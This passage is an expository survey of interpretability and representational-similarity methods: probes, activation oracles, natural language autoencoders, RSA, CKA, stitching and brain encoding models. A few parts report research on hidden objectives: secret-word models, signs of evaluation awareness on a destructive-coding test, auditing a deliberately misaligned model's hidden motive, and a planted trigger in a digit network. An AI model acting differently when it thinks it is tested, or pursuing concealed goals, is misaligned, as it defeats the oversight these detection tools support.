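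The probe may also give large weights to units that don't carry the signal. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus noise and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so the second gets a large weight. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related problem with a probe that separates true from false statements. The experiment broke the probe's direction into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features. Removing features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights changed it only about a third as often.

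Poor decoding does not show that a part is unimportant, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects and represent each patch of an image as a token. In the middle layers, tokens for patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count easily from those tokens, but the tokens no longer influenced the answer. A plausible reason for the middle-layer result is that each token there holds one object's contribution to the count, before the network adds the contributions up.

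### Activation oracles

A linear probe decodes one property, and the researcher must choose that property in advance and provide labelled examples. Two newer tools use a language model as the decoder and describe activations in words.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models, called oracles, to answer arbitrary questions about activations. They rescale an activation v from the model under study to the size of the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, then add the two, so that h becomes h + |h|(v/|v|). A question such as "Is this statement true?" follows as ordinary text. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words just before or after the passage whose activations were recorded.

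The oracles were tested on models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. They still often guess, and give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

An oracle could also succeed by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that, which would reveal nothing beyond the text itself. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then showed the models only a name. The oracles for open models correctly gave details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. Since the facts were in neither the text nor the oracle's training, some of the information must have come from the activations.

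Other benchmarks do not rule out the shortcut. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier tool of the same type on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3 scored 0.64 whether it read the activations or the original text, while Ministral scored 0.61 from the activations and 0.68 from the text. When the describing model knew facts that the model under study did not, it answered from its own knowledge. This is the old problem of an overly powerful decoder, and it is worse here because the decoder already knows so much.

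In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used better training to raise the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but their oracles still frequently invented details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases still had an answer. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks did not outperform simple linear probes.

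### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has such answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The verbaliser receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

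They score the pair of models by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. The score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Initial training of both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

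The two models could develop a private code that allows good reconstruction even when the text is unreadable or untrue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

Individual statements in the explanations are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked explanations from four publicly released autoencoders against the source texts and found that more than 75 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, for example, one explanation called him Kristopher Ellis and then gave two more names. Even so, a second language model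 that read only the explanations could answer questions about the source's topic, tense and other properties with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. Wrong details can still help the reconstructor if they carry information about the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

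Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Their main example is evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 per cent of cases on a test of destructive coding, where Claude's own text never mentioned being tested, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The signs also became rarer when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of how artificial the prompt looks would show the same pattern. The autoencoder has detected a real difference, but "the model believes it is being tested" is one of several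 descriptions that fit.

The explanations can still be useful. Anthropic asked AI auditors to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. The auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B was better at inferring an essay writer's native language from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. But longer training made some explanations less useful, even as reconstruction kept improving. For instance, the explanations less often mentioned plausible methods for solving maths problems.

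Researchers still have to intervene to find out whether a model uses what an explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

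Reading explanations without intervening has not helped to predict what a model will do when its prompt changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and tested which edits to the prompt changed them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked AI agents to predict the results of such edits. Agents given oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoders explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

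## How is the similarity of two sets of representations measured?

A decoder tests for one chosen property at a time. To compare two whole systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain, researchers show both the same stimuli, record their activity and calculate a similarity score for the two sets of representations. The score has to work even when researchers don't know which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

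### Why units can't be matched one to one

Two networks may have different numbers of units, and a neuron in a brain has no counterpart in either. Even in networks of identical design, units in the same position may do different things. If a researcher swaps two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function, but its first unit now does what its second used to do. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) lists several such changes. Training starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same solution will usually arrange it differently across their units. A property carried by a single unit in one network may also be spread over many units in the other.

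Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids the problem by comparing how each system's responses to different stimuli relate to one another. Suppose that, within each system, a cat and a dog produce similar activity, while a car produces very different activity. By this measure, the two systems represent the three stimuli similarly, regardless of how their individual units respond.

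### RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Let X be a matrix of the first system's activity, with one row for each of n stimuli and one column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the second system. The rows of X and Y must refer to the same stimuli, but the columns need not correspond.

RSA calculates the distance between every pair of stimuli within each system, which gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, d_X and d_Y. It then correlates the lists:

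RSA = ρ(d_X, d_Y)

Here ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. The researcher must also choose a distance measure. Rotating the whole set of points leaves Euclidean (straight-line) distances unchanged, but it can change another common measure, 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues brought into the comparison of neural networks in 2019, starts by subtracting each unit's mean activity. For each pair of stimuli i and j, it then takes the inner product of their two activity patterns, K_ij in the first system and L_ij in the second. The score is

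CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums run over all pairs, including each stimulus paired with itself, and the score lies between 0 and 1. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) explains that CKA and RSA compare the same quantities if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances and centres both tables of distances.

Procrustes distance compares the activity patterns themselves. After subtracting the means, the researcher scales X and Y so that the squared entries of each add up to 1, then finds the rotation Q that brings X as close as possible to Y:

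d = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, so d runs from 0 to √2. If one system has fewer units, the researcher can add columns of zeros to its matrix. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) describes this approach for comparing representations of scientific articles.

CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distance do not change when a set of representations is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. Reordering the units doesn't change them either, because it is a combination of rotations and reflections. However, they can change if the set is stretched along only one direction.

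### A worked example

Suppose system A has two units and responds to three stimuli with (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2). The Euclidean distance is 1 between the first and second responses, 2 between the first and third, and √5, or about 2.24, between the second and third.

Rotating the responses by 90 degrees and doubling them gives (0,0), (0,2) and (−4,0). The distances double to 2, 4 and 4.47. Their order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1.

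Stretching A's first axis fourfold instead gives (0,0), (4,0) and (0,2), with distances 4, 2 and 4.47. The first two distances have swapped ranks, so the rank correlation falls to 0.5. But a linear map still converts either system into the other exactly, by multiplying or dividing the first unit's response by four.

| Measure | After rotating and doubling A | After stretching A's first axis |
|---|---|---|
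| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes distance (0 means identical) | 0 | 0.54 |
| Variance explained by linear regression | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the first unit's activity by four doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights on that unit are divided by four. Lin and colleagues give this kind of rescaling as a way to change a similarity score without changing the output. A low score therefore doesn't show that two systems compute different things.

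A measure that ignores stretching can make different networks look alike. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, gives the same score after any invertible linear map is applied to either set of representations. Kornblith and colleagues rejected it because it gives equal weight to directions of strong and weak activity, which makes trained and untrained networks look similar. Avitan and Golan had a similar problem when their flexible matrix W made different networks hard to tell apart.

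*Contravariance Theory* (2026), which mainly argues that hard tasks force networks towards similar solutions, also proves that a linear CKA close to 1 implies a close match by Procrustes distance and by regression. A close match by regression doesn't imply a linear CKA close to 1, as the stretched system shows.

### How much the choice of measure and stimuli matters

Researchers usually can't tell which of two conflicting scores is right, because they don't know how similar the systems really are. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) examines a case where part of the answer is known. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Khaous and Wisniewski measured these resonances in recordings from 15 languages and checked how well 27 representations of the same recordings reproduced the arrangement. The 27 included simple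 sound-frequency features and representations from speech models, audio compressors and untrained networks.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. But much of this agreement arose because trained networks are easy to tell apart from untrained ones. When the controls were removed, the rank correlation between CKA and Procrustes across the remaining 16 representations fell to 0.78.

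The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure. In English, the trained speech models led the simple frequency features by about 0.05 on average. Two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would report leads that differed by 0.146 on average, nearly three times the average lead. The number of vowels did not measurably change the size of the lead, but the ranking of the models became unstable with only five vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that researchers should report exactly which categories they compared. These effect sizes apply to vowels, but every use of RSA or CKA requires the same kind of choice.

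### Similarity by chance

Two unrelated systems can get a high CKA score when there are many units and few stimuli. A stimulus always resembles itself, so the terms K_ii L_ii are positive even when the systems have nothing in common. With few stimuli, these terms make up a large share of the sum. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score that random data produce. When both systems have P units, it simplifies to

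chance CKA ≈ P / (P + n + 1)

With 720 images and 1,000 random units on each side, chance alone gives a similarity of about 0.58. If one side has only 112 units, the full formula gives about 0.28. In the fMRI data that Murphy and colleagues used, the primary visual cortex has roughly 1,000 voxels and one face-responsive area has roughly 112. A researcher could easily conclude that a network layer resembles visual cortex more than the face area when the only difference is the number of voxels.

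Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with fMRI recordings and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. They also shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to another image. Shuffling barely lowered the CKA scores for fMRI and left those for MEG unchanged, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which response was paired with which image. A corrected CKA, which leaves out comparisons of each image with itself, gave zero for random and shuffled data. For the correctly ordered fMRI data it gave small positive scores, and early visual areas matched early network layers best, as earlier studies had found. For the MEG data it showed no similarity.

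The correction reduces the bias but does not remove it. Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimate. They recommend no single measure, but they show that the centred kernel distance, an unnormalised relative of CKA, has an unbiased estimate. However, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activity.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. This inflates the score further, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of layers even for random data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for both effects by shuffling the stimuli in one system many times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. Only 5 per cent of shuffles give a score above a threshold, τ.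 If the observed score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. For example, a raw score of 0.70 with a τ of 0.60 becomes 0.25.

They applied this calibration to a well-known 2024 claim that larger and more capable networks converge on the same representations, even when some process images and others text. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

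Another measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. This measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both systems and counts how many are the same. With 1,024 items, about 1 per cent of neighbours would match by chance, however many units the systems have. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which items are close together, but not in the distances between items.

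### Noise in the recordings and in the training data

Measurement noise lowers correlations. A classical formula gives the observed correlation as about the true correlation times √(r_X r_Y), where r_X and r_Y are the reliabilities of the two datasets, which range from 0 to 1 and are estimated from repeated measurements. If the brain data have a reliability of 0.64 and the network is noiseless, even a perfect model of the brain would score only √0.64 = 0.8. This maximum is called the noise ceiling, and researchers often divide the observed score by it. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) extends this kind of correction to CKA between networks that take different kinds of input. Noise can also inflate uncorrected CKA, because very noisy recordings with many voxels behave like random data.

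Xiong and colleagues worked out how an experimenter should divide limited recording time. For their distance, the error falls in proportion to 1/M + 1/N, where M is the number of stimuli and N the number of neurons. This sum is 0.101 with 1,000 images and 10 neurons, but only 0.02 with 100 images and 100 neurons, which takes the same number of measurements. They found the same pattern in recordings from monkey visual cortex. One presentation of each stimulus is enough if noise is independent across neurons, but an unbiased estimate needs two if neurons share noise, as they often do.

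Noise in the training data can also make two networks' representations dissimilar, even when the networks learn the same task. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on the same task with independently drawn examples and noise. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn. When signal and noise have equal variance, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many examples as inputs, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.5 with twice as many. It is lowest when the network has just enough capacity to fit every example, including the noise. Nonlinear networks trained on real data showed a similar dip. Networks that performed better on new data were not always more similar.

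### When different tasks look alike

Two systems may do different things even if their similarity score is high after correcting for chance and noise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe small networks that answered two unrelated yes-or-no questions about each input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one required a highly nonlinear function. The networks answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the answer to the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

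Distances between stimuli therefore depended mostly on the easy feature. In RSA, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In a version with several tasks of each kind, networks trained on the hard tasks looked more like networks trained on the easy tasks than like other networks with exactly the same training.

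Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also have several solutions that no linear map converts into one another. For example, a network can use different internal boundaries to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and each choice discards different information. If the same is true of brains, two people could compute the same feature in incompatible ways, and a researcher who used the similarity between people as a noise ceiling would dismiss the difference as noise.

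An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step turns encrypted numbers into other encrypted numbers, and decrypting them at any point would give the result of the ordinary calculation up to that point. Because the computer's internal states are encrypted, comparing the distances between them would reveal almost nothing about the algorithm. This shows that a system can compute without readable representations, but it is not evidence that brains do. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler formats.

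Lampinen and colleagues still think these comparisons are useful. The networks that computed both features looked similar to those that computed only the easy one because they shared that computation. It is hard to tell from the score how much else the networks compute.

### When the same answers come from a different organisation

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a network's units were organised while keeping its task the same. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra training goal that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds reached about 98.5 per cent accuracy. Bertram and colleagues then measured how similar each kind was to the ordinary networks, using 20 training runs of each:

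| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with digit specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |

In an encoding manifold, each point is a unit rather than a stimulus, and units with similar responses across the stimuli lie close together. The specialists formed separate clusters for different digits, whereas the ordinary units formed a continuum. The specialist networks also relied on more digit-specific pathways and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2 per cent against 31.8).

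RSA and CKA did not detect the difference because, by definition, they ignore rotations. A rotation can turn ten units that each respond to a single digit into ten that each respond a little to every digit, without changing the distances between the representations of the stimuli. Ignoring rotations removes the need to match units, but it also discards information about how responses are divided among them. A researcher tracing connections between units needs that information, although one asking only which digits a decoder could tell apart does not.

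Bertram and colleagues also analysed recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. A well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to bring most scores near their maximum. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity changes over time, was also largely insensitive to the arrangement of the units.

### Usable information

There is a good case that RSA and CKA measure exactly what they should, which is what a decoder can decode from the activity. On this view, researchers go wrong only when they treat them as measures of mechanism. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Sarah Harvey and colleagues in support. It shows that the centred kernel distance equals the average difference between what linear decoders would decode from the two systems over many random tasks. In Lampinen's networks, most such decoders would pick up the easy feature, so a high similarity score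 would be correct.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, develop the idea further. The usable information that activity Z carries about a property Y is the reduction in uncertainty that a permitted type of decoder can achieve:

usable information = uncertainty about Y without Z − uncertainty about Y given Z

The retina, for example, carries little usable information about cats if the decoder must be linear. Almudévar and Ortega compare two representations by predicting each from the other and keeping the lower of the two fractions of variance explained. If the prediction may use only rotation and overall scaling, the result closely tracks the standard scores, accounting for 94 per cent of the variation in CKA and 91 per cent in RSA across pairs of layers in simple fully connected networks. If any linear map is allowed,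 the similarity is higher. The stretched system in the worked example differs from A when only rotation and scaling are allowed but is identical to it when any linear map is allowed, so neither choice is right for every purpose.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. The researcher takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small layer to connect them. If B is 90 per cent accurate on its own and the combined network is 85.5 per cent accurate, the score is 85.5/90 = 0.95.

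The connection needs to be tested in both directions. Suppose A's representation is the input to some layer and B's is the output of that layer. A connecting layer that copies the original layer will always work from A to B. But a connecting layer from B to A may fail, because the original layer may have discarded information that A's later layers need. Almudévar and Ortega found many such asymmetries among more than 12,000 pairs of layers, and they use the lower of the two scores. A large connecting layer, like an overly powerful decoder, may do part of the task itself. Trying every pair of layers takes time, so Lin and colleagues trained a network to pick promising pairs from the weights alone.

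In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, pairs of layers with representational similarity close to 1 almost always had a stitching score above 0.95, but so did many pairs with low similarity. Two networks can share everything relevant to the task and still differ in what else they represent, such as the background of a photograph. How interchangeable two layers are also depends on the task. With images from 100 classes, pairs of layers were more interchangeable for sorting the images into 20 broad groups than for naming the exact class.

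The guarantee holds only when each representation can be recovered completely from the other, so it is consistent with Lampinen's finding that similar representations can serve different tasks. If the hard feature takes up 5 per cent of the variance, a network without it could match the other 95 per cent and score 0.95. Stitching would expose the difference if the researcher tested the combined network on the hard question. Almudévar and Ortega tested image networks on the classes they were trained to recognise, or on groups of those classes, and compared only networks of the same broad type.

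Every method so far also depends on the inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a network on photographs of house numbers, then trained it further to answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond. The hidden rule had no effect on ordinary images, so comparing the network's behaviour on them before and after the change did not reveal it. They propose comparing the functions that the weights define, without any data. This measure detected the change and traced it to the digit 9. It works only for networks built entirely from additions and multiplications, which excludes standard transformers.

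## Does a network that predicts brain activity compute as the brain does?

An encoding model uses a network's activations for a new stimulus to predict how strongly a particular voxel or neuron will respond to it, whereas RSA and CKA compare two systems without making such predictions. Encoding models based on some networks now predict responses well across much of the visual cortex, but researchers disagree about whether these networks compute as the brain does.

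### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

Suppose a person looks at 9,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner. A researcher shows the same photographs to a network and records the activations of one layer, z(x), for each photograph x. For each voxel, she predicts the response as a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant:

ŷ(x) = w·z(x) + b

With so many weights, the regression could fit the noise in the responses. Ridge regression counters this by penalising large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

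Σ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² + α‖w‖²

where y(x) is the recorded response and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then predicts the responses to new photographs, correlates them with the recorded responses and divides by the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.45 with a ceiling of 0.9 gives a score of 0.5.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, applied this procedure to more than 600 vision networks. To avoid inflating the scores, they used only the training data to choose which layer to compare with each brain region. A high score means only that some weighted sum of units behaves like the voxel, not that any single unit does.

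### Noise ceilings

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by repeating stimuli. Suppose a voxel's true response has a variance of 1 across photographs, and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 4. Averaging 12 repetitions reduces the noise variance to 4/12, so a perfect model's correlation with the average would be √(1/(1 + 4/12)), or about 0.87.

The researcher doesn't know these variances. She can, however, split the repetitions into two sets of six, average each set and correlate the two averages, which in this example gives r = 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the smaller number of repetitions in each half:

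ceiling = √(2r/(1 + r)) = √(1.2/1.6) ≈ 0.87

Without the square root, the result would be 0.75, which is a limit on the variance explained, not on the correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this confusion is common.

In many experiments, each participant watches a film or hears a story only once, so researchers estimate the ceiling from other people instead of from repetitions. One method correlates a voxel's activity in one person with the average activity at the same location in everyone else. But even if a film evokes the same underlying signals in two people, that location may mix them differently in each person. Maier and colleagues prove that, as the number of participants grows, the estimate approaches the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the person's mixture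 and the average one, so scanning more people would not remove the error. If a voxel carries two signals equally and the average voxel carries only the first, the cosine is 0.71, and a true ceiling of 0.8 is estimated as 0.57. A network can exceed this estimate because the researcher fits its weights to each person separately.

Another method estimates the ceiling by predicting a person's voxel from all the voxels of the other participants, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of participants. In principle it can find the right mixture of voxels, but with recordings of realistic length the regression overfits. In simulations by Maier and colleagues, the estimate levelled off well below the true ceiling, which may explain why models often score above ceilings estimated this way. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range of scores. For example,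 a raw correlation of 0.4 with a lower bound of 0.5 would give a score between 0.4 and 0.8.

A ceiling estimated from other individuals can also hide what a model misses. Lampinen and colleagues cite data on language comprehension in which people share a few dimensions of activity, but most of each person's explainable variance lies outside those dimensions. A network could reach the between-person ceiling without predicting any of that variance. Whether this matters depends on the research question. A researcher interested only in what brains have in common should exclude signals specific to individuals, which lowers the true ceiling.

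### Brain scores from 2014 to 2026

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of object recognition. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best network accounted for about half of the explainable variance. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for such comparisons. One of its tests uses responses to 3,200 images at 168 recording sites in IT.

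Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language in 2021. They tested 43 language models, and the best predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. However, the researchers estimated the ceiling on explainable variance by extrapolating from other participants, the method that Maier and colleagues found to give low estimates.

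Gokce and colleagues tested their vision networks on eight datasets, from electrode recordings in monkeys to human fMRI, EEG and MEG. Scores rose with the amount of training but levelled off. Architecture mattered a great deal when networks had little training, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by the brain, did well in that range. Most architectures converged on similar scores as training increased.

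Training the networks partly on brain data raised scores by no more than about 0.02. Collecting more brain data for the regression raised them most. With all the available data, linear regression scored 0.80 on one set of monkey recordings, 0.69 on the largest fMRI dataset and 0.25 on the noisiest EEG dataset. For four datasets, extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a score of 1.0. The extrapolation is long, but it suggests that a low score may reflect too little data for the regression as much as a poor network.

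Networks that recognize objects better do not always predict brain activity better. Gokce and colleagues found that average scores rose with accuracy, but with diminishing returns. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that, across 135 networks, predictions of IT neurons became worse as accuracy on ImageNet improved. The two studies used different networks and recordings, so the trend Yamins found in 2014 may not hold for every set of networks or recordings.

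Researchers can also train a whole network to predict neural activity. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a foundation model of the mouse visual cortex, a large model that they trained on recordings from many mice and could adapt to new mice. It predicts neural activity from videos, and its predictions have a normalised correlation of about 0.7 with the recorded activity.

*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) used moving patterns to examine the internal stages of a model that predicts neural activity in mice. Many units in the early stages responded strongly throughout each trial, whatever the pattern or direction. The mouse retina has no such cells. The recurrent stage, which carries information forward in time, most closely resembled the visual cortex. Units in the next stage formed many specialised groups, which the model then combined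 to imitate individual neurons. Training required only the final output to match the mouse's neural activity, so it did not force the earlier stages to process visual input as the mouse does. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin".

### Contravariance theory

The case for shared computation starts from the 2014 networks, whose internal weights were trained to recognise objects and were not fitted to the brain. Their activity came to match that of neurons anyway. Early layers also tend to match early visual areas best, while later layers tend to match later areas. One explanation, which Rosa Cao and Yamins called the contravariance principle, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard task are likely to resemble each other.

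Yamins and Aran Nayebi turn this idea into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts one into the other. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond, apart from scaling. Many networks use units that output max(t, 0), where t is the unit's weighted input, so the output bends at t = 0. Suppose network A's units bend where either of two signals crosses zero, while network B's units bend along the diagonals between them. Before the bends, a linear map can convert A's values into B's. Afterwards it cannot, because no linear map can move a bend. If two networks match linearly both before and after this step, the units that matter for the task must therefore bend in the same places. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of units that correspond:

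share of matched units ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number the task requires in that layer. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600, at least 60 per cent must correspond.

Another theorem shows that if two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match linearly, their earlier layers must also match, except in special cases that have zero probability when weights are chosen at random. If the final layers match only approximately, the error can grow with each layer back. If it doubled at every layer, the squared error would be 1,024 times larger after five layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the actual growth rates for standard networks.

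They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable, but only if both are minimal in this sense and learning does not lead networks to the special cases. Nobody has established either condition for brains. The argument also requires the brain and the network to solve the same task, and a visual system does much more than name objects.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

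In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether brain scores would identify the right model if that model were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with a network of known architecture and tried to predict the activity of its units from six candidates, including convolutional networks, the recurrent CORnet-S and a vision transformer. One candidate had the same architecture as the target, usually with a different random start to training. They measured the target's units without noise and sampled 3,000 per layer, a far larger share than in a typical brain experiment.

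The right architecture had the highest regression score for most layers, but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored higher. From those scores, a neuroscientist would have wrongly inferred that the target was recurrent. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes only narrowly.

In practice, no candidate will have exactly the brain's architecture, so Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify the broad type of architecture. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. The two types' scores overlapped for most layers. In the convolutional network ResNet34, they did not differ significantly for six layers with regression and seven with CKA.

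When very different networks were used to predict real recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.016. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A researcher who had found the right architecture might therefore be unable to tell from the score.

Contravariance theory, which holds that hard tasks force representations to converge, offers a partial reply. If it is right, these networks should have similar scores, because they all learned to classify the same photographs. The result would then count against inferring an architecture from a score, but not against inferring shared representations. In Marr's terms, a brain score might be evidence about the algorithm even when it is weak evidence about the implementation.

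Better experiments could also help tell the candidates apart. Natural photographs distinguished them better than textures and noise did, and CKA separated them more clearly when it was computed from every unit. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli for which rival architectures make different predictions. For example, testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing could distinguish a network with only local connections from a densely connected one.

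### Changing the score without changing the task

Brain scores can also vary within a single network. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, changed a trained network's weights in directions that barely affected its outputs, correcting any drift after each small step. They applied this method to the network that led Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, steering it towards better or worse predictions of IT. Its top answer stayed the same for at least 94 per cent of images, but its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider spread than the 0.074 found across seven different architectures.

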